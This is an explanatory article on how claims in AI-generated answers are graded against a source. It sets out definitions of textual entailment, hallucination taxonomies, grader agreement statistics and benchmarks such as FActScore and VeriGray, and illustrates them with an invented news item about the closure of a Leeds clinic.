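# Grading AI answers against a source: the line between inference and fabrication

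## How a model's answer is checked against a source

A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing writing. People use these models to summarise reports and to answer questions from documents that a search system fetches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A fluent answer may still contain statements that the documents do not support, so developers want to check it, preferably automatically. The text they check it against is the *source*. A *claim* is one checkable statement in the answer, and a *grader* is the person or model that decides whether the source supports the claim.

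Some claims are easier to check against a source than others. Suppose the source is this invented three-sentence news item: "The Leeds clinic closed on 3 May. Staff were told on 1 May. The manager declined to comment." The table lists seven claims that might appear in answers about it. The verdicts in the last column are guesses at what graders would decide.

| Claim | What takes a reader from the source to the claim | Likely verdict |
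|---|---|---|
| A. The Leeds clinic closed on 3 May. | Nothing; it repeats the first sentence | Supported |
| B. The clinic in Leeds shut in early May. | Rewording, with a looser date | Supported |
| C. Staff had two days' notice. | Counting from 1 May to 3 May | Supported, for most graders |
| D. A clinic in England closed. | Knowing where Leeds is | Split |
| E. Staff had not been told before 1 May. | Assuming that 1 May was the first they heard | Split |
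| F. The closure took staff by surprise. | Guessing how people react to short notice | Split |
| G. It closed because it was losing money. | Nothing in the item bears on this | Not supported |

Few graders would disagree about claims A and G. Claim D needs background knowledge, which is something a reader already knows and adds to the source. A grader told to use only the source may reject it, and Leeds could also be the one in Alabama. Claim E is harder to grade. The item dates one announcement and mentions no earlier one, so most readers will conclude that there was none, but managers could have warned staff in March that the clinic was at risk. Claim C depends on the same assumption, since staff who heard in March had more than two days' notice, but it would probably pass because it looks like simple subtraction. Claim F adds a state of mind. Surprise is likely with only two days' notice,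 unless rumours had been going round for weeks.

### From claims to a score

A lot of later work builds on the procedure in *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They asked language models for short biographies and broke each one into "atomic facts", sentences that carry a single piece of information. Annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the percentage of all the facts that were marked supported, and ChatGPT at the time scored 58%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to grade, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported material.

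Today a model usually splits the answer into claims, and does it well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two of its authors of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, three were missing, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. A subtler fault is losing the connection between two statements. If claim G is split into "the clinic closed" and "the clinic was losing money", the word "because" is lost and the grader never checks the cause. The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore count a split as unfaithful if it drops a causal or temporal relation in the original sentence.

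The verdict can take several forms. The pipeline in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a grading model the question, a reference answer, the retrieved evidence and the claim, and the model returns "supported", "irrelevant", "unverifiable" or "non-factual". Only "supported" counts in the answer's favour. Grading with any set of labels requires assuming that each claim has a correct label. Min and colleagues state this assumption openly. Their definition assumes that support is "undebatable", that all facts matter equally and that the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the first of these as a requirement that support "has to be undebatable", which claims D to F do not meet.

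The grader then combines the verdicts on single claims into one score. Under the *FActScore* rule, an answer with all seven Leeds claims gets 3 out of 7, or 43%, from a grader who accepts only A to C, and 86% from one who accepts everything except G. In other projects, one bad claim can fail the whole answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks from Google that ranks models, includes a test on requests about long documents in which an answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. Both graders would fail the seven-claim answer under this rule. The reward in *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains models for medical reasoning, likewise sets a minimum for each claim, so well-supported claims cannot make up for a fabricated one. People who give a single verdict on a whole summary seem more forgiving. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found that such verdicts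 mostly follow the average of sentence-by-sentence judgments more closely than the minimum. The choice of rule depends partly on how strict the grader should be.

A ranking based on these scores needs to guard against empty answers. *FActScore* measures only precision, so a model can score well by stating few facts. The FACTS graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, therefore make a second pass to disqualify answers that do not address the request. In one example from the FACTS paper, a user asks for the main reasons revenue fell, and the document fully supports the reply, but the reply names none of them: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

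Neither benchmark was designed to target claims like D to F. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and leave little to debate, and the FACTS instructions steered prompt writers away from tasks that require logical reasoning or interpreting an author's meaning. Both sets of scores therefore come from material on which graders should find it easiest to agree.

### Faithfulness, entailment and hallucination

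A grader who looks only at the source is measuring *faithfulness*, which is whether the source supports a claim, whatever is true in the world. *Factuality* is whether the claim is true in the world, whatever the source contains. If the Leeds clinic really was losing money, claim G is factual and still unfaithful. If the reporter got the date wrong, claim A is faithful and false. (Researchers who call a model's *reasoning* faithful mean something else, namely that the steps it writes out reflect why it produced its answer; *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses the word in that sense.)

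The distinction between inference and fabrication owes much to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, in which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four automatic systems wrote most of the summaries, and journalists wrote the rest. Of the journalists' summaries, 77% contained something that the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were true, because journalists add facts they already know, such as the year of an election. More than 90% of what the automatic systems added from outside the article was wrong. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may use background knowledge if the result is factual, but acknowledge that the field had no consensus on this.

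Many graders reach a verdict using natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which a person or model reads two texts and labels the second as following from the first (*entailment*), conflicting with it (*contradiction*) or neither (*neutral*). *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes the grading version, in which the source is the first text, each claim is the second, and the probability of entailment measures support. Maynez and colleagues tried this with an entailment model trained on pairs of single sentences. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the best measure of word overlap, which was a clear improvement but far from enough to replace human judges.

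The labels work for the easy cases in the clinic example. A and B are entailments, and "The clinic closed on 1 May" is a contradiction. But "neutral" covers both F, which the source gives some reason to believe, and G, which it gives no reason to believe. E could be labeled entailment or neutral, depending on which definition of "follows" the grader uses.

The usual classification of errors has the same difficulty. Researchers call unsupported output *hallucination* and divide it into two kinds. Ji and colleagues (2023), quoted in van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), define *intrinsic* hallucination as output that "contradicts the source" and *extrinsic* hallucination as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. These are close to the NLI labels "contradiction" and "neutral". Maynez and colleagues, who used the terms earlier, distinguished the two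 kinds by where the material comes from. For them, an intrinsic hallucination combines words and ideas from the source in a way the source does not support, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside the source. The two versions usually agree, but they differ on the claim "The manager told staff on 1 May". Every part of the claim is in the news item, but who told the staff is not stated. Maynez and colleagues would have to call the claim intrinsic, and Ji and colleagues would have to call it extrinsic.

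In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) kept the older version and found they needed another label, "paraphrase error", for rewording that shifts the meaning without adding a new fact. In one of their examples, an American official *suggests* in the article that Pakistan could lose favourable treatment, but *warns* of it in the summary.

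None of these schemes settles D to F. Maynez and colleagues do not count anything "that can be inferred from the document" as hallucination, but someone still has to decide what can be inferred. Van Deemter faced this problem while preparing a study of computer-written advertisements. Some of the texts contained information that was absent from the input but that a reader could infer from it with high probability. He asks, "are these hallucinations or not?" but does not answer.

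### How far graders agree

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same verdict, but two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the graders agree, and A<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each label, then

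kappa = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>),

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two annotators agree on 70 of 100 items. Chance alone would give 54, and kappa comes to about 0.35. The correction matters most when one label is very common. If 95% of items belong to one category, chance agreement is 90.5%, and annotators who agree 90% of the time are doing slightly worse than chance.

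The FACTS graders show this effect. Human raters accepted about 79% of the answers in a 320-answer test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human rating on 76% of the answers and GPT-5 on 72%, so a grader that accepted everything would have matched more often than either. The team chose these two models because they scored best on a measure that weights accepted and rejected answers equally, but the paper's figures for precision and recall imply a kappa of only about 0.3 for each. However, kappa can be low on lopsided data even when graders nearly always match, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside it.

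People do not agree perfectly with each other either. Tanaka and colleagues had six annotators decide, sentence by sentence, whether a summary was faithful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators), was 0.39 when they worked alone and 0.51 on another batch, where they could see the spread of everyone's labels and revise their own. A high kappa does not guarantee that the verdicts are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses may share a prejudice, and a whole panel of graders could accept claim E because none of them had thought of a warning in March.

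### The score as a training reward

Developers also use these scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the *reward*. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studies such a reward for long answers written from retrieved passages. A checking model estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence. A sentence counts as supported if that probability reaches a set threshold, and the reward is the share of supported sentences.

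A common algorithm for this, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several answers to the same question; Pham and colleagues used eight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, the *advantage*, applies to every word of the answer. Training makes those words more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Another method, DPO, trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two finished answers.

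Suppose a model writes four answers about the clinic, each of two sentences: A and C, A and F, B and F, A and G. If the grader rejects both F and G, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Only the first answer beats the average. The two answers containing F get an advantage of −0.58, which also makes the model less likely to write the good sentences in them, A and B. If the grader accepts F but still rejects G, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The same two answers then get +0.58, and the model learns to write F, the claim that the closure took staff by surprise.

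## What it means for a conclusion to follow from a text

Whether the Leeds news item supports claim E, that staff had not been told before 1 May, depends on what it means for a claim to follow from a source. Researchers call this relation *textual entailment*. The Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, tested programs on it, and natural language inference (NLI) is essentially the same task under a newer name. Researchers put far more effort into building the programs than into defining the relation. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) tried to correct this in *Defining Textual Entailment* by testing thirteen definitions on pairs of sentences.

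### Definitions from logic

The weakest candidate for what "follows from" means is *material implication*, the "if … then" of introductory logic courses. Under this definition, a claim fails to follow from a source only when the source is true and the claim is false, so a true claim follows from any source, and a false source entails every claim. "Oswego is the capital of New York" would entail "El Paso is the capital of Texas" because Oswego is not the capital.

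A source *strictly implies* a claim if the source could not be true while the claim is false. Formal linguists say that the claim must be true in every possible world where the source is true, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) explain in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. The Oswego pair no longer counts under this definition, because Oswego could have been a capital without El Paso being one. But a source that contradicts itself is true in no possible world, so it strictly implies every claim. Long documents often contain a contradiction. If a report gave two different dates for one event, a grader who applied strict implication literally would have to accept anything a model wrote about the report.

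*Relevant implication* adds that the derivation must use the source, so a claim that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is or is not the capital of Texas", no longer follows from every source. But a theorem still follows relevantly from its axioms even if the proof is a major achievement or nobody has found it yet, and few people would say that a page of axioms supports an answer that states the theorem.

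Strict and relevant implication also exclude conclusions that nearly every reader would draw. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not strictly imply that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could come to belong to another country. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" does not strictly imply that anyone died, because the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Korman and colleagues also tried a definition based on belief, in which a claim follows from a source if nobody could believe the source without believing the claim. That definition fails because someone who thinks Paris is in Italy could believe that there are Algerians in Paris without believing that there are any in France.

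### From what readers infer to what they may infer

Under the most widely cited definition, by Dagan, Dolan, Magnini and Roth (2009), a source entails a claim if, typically, a human reading the source would infer that the claim is most probably true. An earlier version, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote, assumed common background knowledge and came with a warning that it was "clearly not mature yet". The definition gives the expected answer for the Algerians and the passengers. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) added that background knowledge alone must not be enough to establish the claim, so a grader cannot accept a claim just because it is true.

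Korman and colleagues keep the appeal to readers but change the wording four times, in response to these pairs:

| Source | Claim | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lions are dangerous | I am reading something right now | Readers would infer it, but from the act of reading | The inference must start from the source |
| All your base are belong to us | The author is not a native English speaker | Readers infer it from the bad grammar | The inference must start from what the source asserts |
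| Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath | Charles does not have ablutophobia (an extreme fear of bathing) | It follows, but hardly any reader would think of it | "Would infer" becomes "would be justified in inferring" |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | It is most probably true, but the source leaves the winner open | Drop "most probably" |

A source entails a claim if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim from the source's statements.

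The third repair changes the grader's question from whether readers "would infer" a claim, which a survey could settle, to whether they "would be justified in inferring" it, which requires judging the inference itself. The change helps some claims, like the one about Charles, and hurts others. Suppose most readers of the Leeds item assumed that the clinic was short of money, because they had heard of other clinics closing for that reason. Claim G might then pass under the older definition, but it would fail under the new one if the assumption was only a habit of thought.

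For Korman and colleagues, an inference is justified, roughly, if it is reasonable given what the reader knows, and they refer to an epistemology textbook for more detail. The reader must have the reasons that justify the inference. If every news channel has reported that Smith was found guilty, there is a justification for believing that he was, but a person who has not seen the news does not have it. Korman and colleagues also make entailment relative to a group of readers. For New Zealanders, who know the city, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand, but for most other people it does not.

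A developer can follow this advice by naming the intended readers in the grading instructions. That settles whose knowledge counts, but in practice the grader still has to judge whether the inference is reasonable. Two graders could accept the definition, have the same readers in mind and still disagree about claim E.

The raffle repair separates support from probability. With one ticket in a million, John has almost certainly lost, yet the claim that he lost does not follow. The claim that some passengers died does follow from "most survived", although it is less certain than John's loss, since a reporter still waiting for news could have written the same sentence. A grader who accepted any claim above a fixed probability would have to accept the raffle claim before the crash claim. (The raffle source does support "John almost certainly lost", which is a different claim.)

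Inferring a claim is also different from believing it. A reader can infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "The moon is made of green cheese" and believe neither. Faithfulness depends on this distinction, which also applies when a source contradicts itself. For example, a witness might testify that she and the suspect were at a friend's house at 7:30, and later say that they were at the gym at 7:30. The transcript entails each statement, but the contradiction doesn't make it entail every other claim.

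### What the author is committed to

A different approach is to ask what the source's author has taken responsibility for. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) assume in *Local Textual Inference* that the author is trustworthy, and they sort inferences into three well-defined kinds and one vaguer kind.

*Entailment*, in the narrower sense, follows from what the author asserts and what the words mean. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John". Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but "Bill didn't murder John" leaves open whether he killed him. Matching words is therefore a poor test of entailment. "All companies have to file annual reports" entails that all Fortune 500 companies have to, even though "Fortune 500" doesn't appear in the source.

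*Conventional implicature* covers what an author takes for granted while asserting something else. Zaenen and colleagues use the term to include what many linguists call presupposition. Both "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commit the author to Bush being right. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to Ames's success, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not. If a model summarises the second Ames sentence as "Ames was a successful spy", it uses only words from the source but adds a commitment that the author avoided.

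*Conversational implicature* depends on assuming that a cooperative author says as much as she knows. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, because an author who knew that all had died would have said so. But she can *cancel* the implicature without contradicting herself by adding, "In fact we fear that all of them are dead." Zaenen and colleagues would accept such inferences when the source is a single sentence that does not cancel them, and would label them separately in a more developed task. They exclude implicatures that depend on a particular setting, such as a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting.

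Their fourth kind is world knowledge, which includes the calendar and stable facts like Baghdad being in Iraq. They admit that its limits are unclear, and they find the RTE answers inconsistent about where those limits lie.

By these standards, several of the official RTE answers were wrong. One accepted "Hippopotamus attacks human" based on a sentence about hippos coming into conflict with people. Another accepted that green cards are now difficult to get based on a statement that they are becoming more difficult to get, although something can become harder and still be easy. A third accepted a kidnapping as fact when the source only reported a claim attributed to al Qaida. These mistakes resemble the "paraphrase errors" that Tanaka and colleagues found in summaries.

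A reader can be justified in inferring something that the author is not committed to. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen (2006), in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, contrast what an author is committed to with what a reader "may feel entitled to infer". "Ed did not refuse to participate" might lead a reader to think that Ed took part, but the author could add that he was not even eligible. Readers of "Ed was able to open the door" will probably infer that he opened it, "and justifiably so", although the author could add that he kept it closed. The claim that Ed opened the door should therefore pass under Korman and colleagues' definition, but a grader who accepts only what the author is strictly committed to should reject it. The earlier paper had counted conversational implicatures as a type of commitment, so even Karttunen, who worked on both, did not always count the same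 things as commitments.

### Manning's case for ordinary judgment

Manning's *Papers and publications* lists his reply to Zaenen and colleagues as a 2006 Stanford manuscript with "it's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it" in its title. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Manning objected to rules about which inferences a context permits. He wanted annotation tasks that untrained people would find natural, and programs that model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures.

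The abstract of a talk in Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* gives an example of the kind of judgment he meant. The source reports that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss the abolition of farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A reader should conclude that the two men have met and that the US has farming subsidies, but it would be "a big mistake" to conclude that Bush abolished the European ones. People can see this without training in linguistics. According to the taxonomy, they are right about the American subsidies because people who discuss abolishing subsidies take for granted that they exist.

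Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen responded in the same year, and the disagreement has continued since. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) trace a conflict between logical and common-sense inference back to that disagreement, and they blame the conflict for many opposing labels in NLI data. For example, most people would probably accept that "The woman is cutting a tomato" entails "The woman is slicing a tomato", but a logician will label the pair neutral because she might be cutting squares. Kalouli and colleagues propose recording both answers, with a single label for strict logic and a spread of labels for common sense.

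In practice the field has moved towards Manning's position. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find no formal consensus, but the large NLI datasets rely on untrained annotators with short instructions. Both sides agreed that "inference" was a better word than "entailment" for the task, and *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) would also choose it if the field were starting over.

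Manning's position is appealing for grading AI answers because most people who read them are ordinary readers. His test is less useful for claims like E, which people interpret differently. The taxonomy does not settle E either, but it lets a grader trace the disagreement to E being a conversational implicature, and the developer can then decide whether those count. Manning also helped organise a later pilot, described by the Stanford NLP Group, that required systems to give more informative verdicts by distinguishing claims a text contradicts from claims it leaves unknown, and to justify their decisions.

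### A separate label for implied meaning

A more recent proposal, *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025), keeps ordinary judgments but labels entailment as *explicit* or *implied*. Explicit entailment follows from the wording and grammar of the source, while implied entailment needs a further step, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge or an understanding of conversation. In the paper's opening example, Kim read some peer reviews and then "had to go stuff himself with cheesecake". The text explicitly entails that Kim read the reviews and implies that he found them unpleasant and ate an unusual amount of cheesecake.

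The new label is broader than Zaenen and colleagues' category of conversational implicature, and Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that it merges distinctions that linguists and philosophers make. It could still help graders, since a developer could accept explicit entailments automatically and set a separate policy for implied ones. Havaldar and colleagues suggest evaluating summaries as one application.

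Their measurements also suggest that some graders have learned a strict standard that their developers didn't choose. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of entailment apart and ran it on the entailments in four existing NLI datasets. It classified 4% to 9% of them as implied in three datasets and 16% in the fourth, ANLI, whose creators had collected examples that models got wrong. They then trained a model on each dataset and tested it on their own examples. The models trained on the first three recognised at least 90% of explicit entailments but only 50% to 53% of implied ones. The model trained on ANLI recognised 71% of the implied ones. A grader trained on the older data may reject implied claims because it has seen few of them.

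The new dataset is not a neutral standard, though. A language model wrote most of it from existing collections of social situations and indirect answers, and the paper's own six authors checked a sample. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Some of the labels look generous. For example, Teresa asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies, "I could do with a stiff drink." The dataset labels "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" as entailed, which the paper defines as definitely correct, but Alicia may want to drink alone. Havaldar and colleagues concede that an implied entailment may follow for some readers and not for others.

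### The seven Leeds claims

The next table applies these definitions to the claims about the Leeds clinic. Several entries are open to argument, especially for E and F.

| Claim | Strict implication | A typical reader would infer it | A reader would be justified (Korman and colleagues) | Kind of inference (Zaenen and colleagues) | Label (Havaldar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Closed on 3 May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entailment | Explicit |
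| B. Shut in early May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entailment | Explicit |
| C. Two days' notice | No | Yes | Yes, if E is | Conversational implicature plus the calendar | Implied |
| D. A clinic in England | No | Yes, if they know Leeds | Yes, for the same readers | World knowledge | Implied |
| E. Not told before 1 May | No | Probably | Arguable | Conversational implicature | Implied |
| F. Took staff by surprise | No | Many would | Only that it is likely | None | Implied or neutral |
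| G. Was losing money | No | No | No | None | Neutral |

Claim C depends on E unless "two days' notice" means "at least two days' notice", and people rarely read numbers that way. Korman and colleagues mention a similar case from the RTE guidelines, under which a report of 30 deaths in a train accident does not entail "27 people died in a train accident". Readers take the second sentence to mean exactly 27. So a grader who accepts C but rejects E as unsupported is inconsistent.

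As in the raffle example, Claim F is likely, but the item contains nothing about how staff reacted. F is therefore weaker than the claim that Kim disliked his reviews, because the sentence about Kim describes what he did after reading them.

### Long chains and later sentences

Unlike logical implication, textual entailment is *context-sensitive*, so the same words can support a claim in one setting and not in another. Whether a claim follows can depend on the reader, as in the Tauranga example, or on the surrounding conversation. In an example from *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation*, someone asks whether Mr. X is a good linguist and gets the reply, "Well, he speaks excellent English." The listener concludes that he is not, but would not conclude this if the question had been about his English. When the source is an interview, a grader therefore needs the questions as well as the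 answers.

Entailment is also *non-transitive*, meaning that a source can entail a second statement, and the second a third, without the source entailing the third. Korman and colleagues show this with a proof of a hundred steps. Each step follows easily from the one before, but a typical reader who has the axioms and not the proof would not be justified in inferring the theorem. An answer that sets out all the steps could supply that justification, so a grader might reasonably accept the theorem with its proof and reject the theorem alone.

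Chains of inference about everyday matters have a second weakness, because each step may be only probable. Suppose a reader starts from the statement that staff were told on 1 May and infers, in turn, that they first heard on that day, that managers kept the closure from them until then, that managers did not want them to know, and that managers were afraid staff would resist. Each step is small, but the last claim is close to an accusation, and the news item gives almost no reason to believe it. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be only about 66%.

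A grader should compare each claim with the source, never with the previous claim in the answer. *FActScore* does this by grading claims one at a time. Small departures from the source can still add up when a model summarises a summary, or when a grading model reaches a verdict through several plausible steps of its own.

Finally, entailment is *non-monotonic*, which means that adding text can remove a conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding premises never does this. Korman and colleagues quote a passage from the children's book *The Giving Tree* that ends "And the tree was happy." The passage entails that the tree was happy, but it no longer does once the next sentence, "But not really," is added. Sarcasm can also remove a conclusion. "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, unless it follows a sentence about him being late because he forgot, once again, to set his alarm.

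This matters when a search system gives the grader only part of a document. Suppose the Leeds item had a fourth sentence, "Managers had first told them about the closure in March." Claims A, B and D would still follow, but C and E would be false and F would lose its support. A grader who saw only the first three sentences could reasonably accept C and E, and could not know that the full article contradicts them.

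## How much background knowledge a reader may add

A grader who accepts claim D, that a clinic in England closed, relies on a fact that is not in the Leeds news item. The usual definition of textual entailment permits this because it assumes common background knowledge, but it doesn't specify which knowledge is common. Zaenen and colleagues found that an early RTE test set was inconsistent about this. In one pair, the source reports the death of a farmer who had been in contact with cows suffering from "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". The claim is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, and the official answer was that it follows. In another pair, the source mentions the "Teen Spirit" coda of Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana. The claim is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, and the official answer was that it does not follow.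 The official answers therefore allowed a reader to add what BSE stands for, although the letters can also mean the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination, but not the knowledge that people shorten the title of a famous song.

NIST's rule that background knowledge alone must not establish a claim would treat the two pairs alike. Both these claims are general facts that anyone could look up without reading the source, so both should fail. Claim D should pass, because nobody could learn that a clinic in Leeds has closed just from knowing where Leeds is.

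*Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (LoBue and Yates, 2011) examines what kinds of knowledge readers add. LoBue and Yates went through 600 pairs of sources and claims from the fifth RTE challenge. They set aside the pairs with no definite answer and those that a reader could settle mostly from knowledge of the language, which left 108. One of the two researchers then spent more than three months writing out the steps from each source to its answer. In one pair, the source is about a woman who gave birth to octuplets and has six other children, and the claim is that she has 14 children. A reader has to know that octuplets are eight children and that eight and six make 14.

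The 108 arguments used 221 statements of this sort, and LoBue and Yates sorted nearly all of them into 20 kinds. Five students who repeated the sorting agreed almost perfectly on arithmetic (a kappa of 0.97) and geography (0.93). They agreed much less on cultural knowledge (0.27), such as the idea that a half-hour drive is "near", although there were only about five such statements. The figures measure whether people can tell what kind of knowledge an inference uses, not whether they would allow it, but they suggest that graders could apply a rule like "allow arithmetic and geography" fairly consistently.

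### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which people can apply without a background in linguistics. A sentence meets the standard if a "generic hearer" would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to the source, …" followed by that sentence. The generic hearer is an idealised reader with no special knowledge of whoever wrote the text.

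Before applying the test, the grader must work out what the sentence means in context. In the paper's main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The statement to check is therefore "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the answer passes. Annotators work out the meaning without seeing the source, because they might otherwise use it to make sense of an answer that is unclear on its own.

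The test works well on some of the Leeds claims. "According to the news item, staff had two days' notice" sounds acceptable. "According to the news item, the closure took staff by surprise" does not, because it credits the reporter with something she did not write. "According to the news item, a clinic in England closed" is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues needed a rule for such cases, and one option they mention is to accept a bare place name if no other well-known place shares it. Leeds in Alabama is probably not well known enough to prevent a reader from taking "Leeds" to mean the English city.

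Annotators were told to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. For example, a document that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 does not support "late 1904". But some answers are hard to judge without assumptions. Suppose a source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To confirm that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a reader must add the three numbers and also know that these films make up the trilogy, which many people know but some do not.

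The generic hearer is the weak point of the definition. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators' culture and expertise will affect their verdicts. Their own annotators were nine full-time workers in Hyderabad, trained together over several rounds, and five of them judged each answer. They agreed fairly well, with values between 0.69 and 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. When two of the researchers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks, the annotators' agreement with them was lower, at 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers to questions. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, and the researchers tended to be stricter. For example, the annotators, but not the researchers, accepted an answer that named John Mayer as the founder of a charity when the passage credited only "mayer". The team's agreement may partly reflect its shared training,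 so a different team could agree just as well on a different standard.

### VeriGray: a separate label for outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the generic hearer leaves too much to the individual annotator. Its main example is a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will consider this fully supported, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't follow golf will see no mention of tournament victories in the story.

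Ding and colleagues give such sentences their own label, *Out-Dependent*, and define it formally along with the other labels. Let S be the source, K knowledge from outside it, and x the sentence to grade. S ⊨ x means that S logically implies x, S ⊭ x means that it does not, and ¬x is the denial of x. K excludes knowledge of the language, including pragmatics (how people use context to convey more than the words mean), because Ding and colleagues treat that knowledge as part of every document. They also assume that S and K never contradict each other.

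| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | S ⊨ x, and every event, relation or state in x has an equivalent in S | Two sentences about a Russian jet, one on when it was shot down and one on the opening of its "black box", become one sentence |
| Implicitly-Supported | S ⊨ x, but x is not Explicitly-Supported | Source: the 2007 championships were also awarded without bidding. Summary: this is not the first time it has happened |
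| Out-Dependent | S ⊭ x, but S and K together imply x | Six green jackets become six Masters titles |
| Fabricated | S implies neither x nor ¬x, and S and K together do not imply x | Source: a day with five holes-in-one equalled a record. Summary: one player tied the record by scoring two |
| Contradicting | S ⊨ ¬x | Source: José Aldo is defending his title against Conor McGregor for the eighth time. Summary: it is McGregor's eighth defence |
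| Ambiguous | The source or the sentence has several readings, and they get different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where 2007 could be the year of the protests (supported) or of the move (not supported) |

A seventh label, No-Fact, covers sentences with nothing to check, such as an offer to tell the user more. Ding and colleagues group Out-Dependent and Ambiguous together as "Not Sure" because competent annotators might disagree about them. In natural language inference, an Out-Dependent sentence would usually be labeled "neutral", as would an invented one.

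The new label would also resolve the inconsistency Zaenen and colleagues found. If the meaning of BSE and the song's short title both count as outside knowledge, both claims are Out-Dependent, and a developer can accept or reject them together.

Ding and colleagues used the labels to build a test set called VeriGray, taking documents and some of the summaries from an earlier collection, FaithBench. They added summaries written by newer models, including GPT-5, for a total of 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. The annotators were two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI. If the document did not directly support a sentence, they searched the web with Bing, and they had to cite a reliable page before labeling the sentence Out-Dependent. The second annotator reviewed the first one's work. Five language models then judged the sentences outside the two "Not Sure" classes,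 and the annotators rechecked any sentence on which a model disagreed with them.

Of all the sentences, 61% were Explicitly-Supported, 13% Implicitly-Supported, 12% Fabricated, 9% Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% Ambiguous. These models were told to rely solely on the passage, so that instruction does not stop a model from using outside knowledge.

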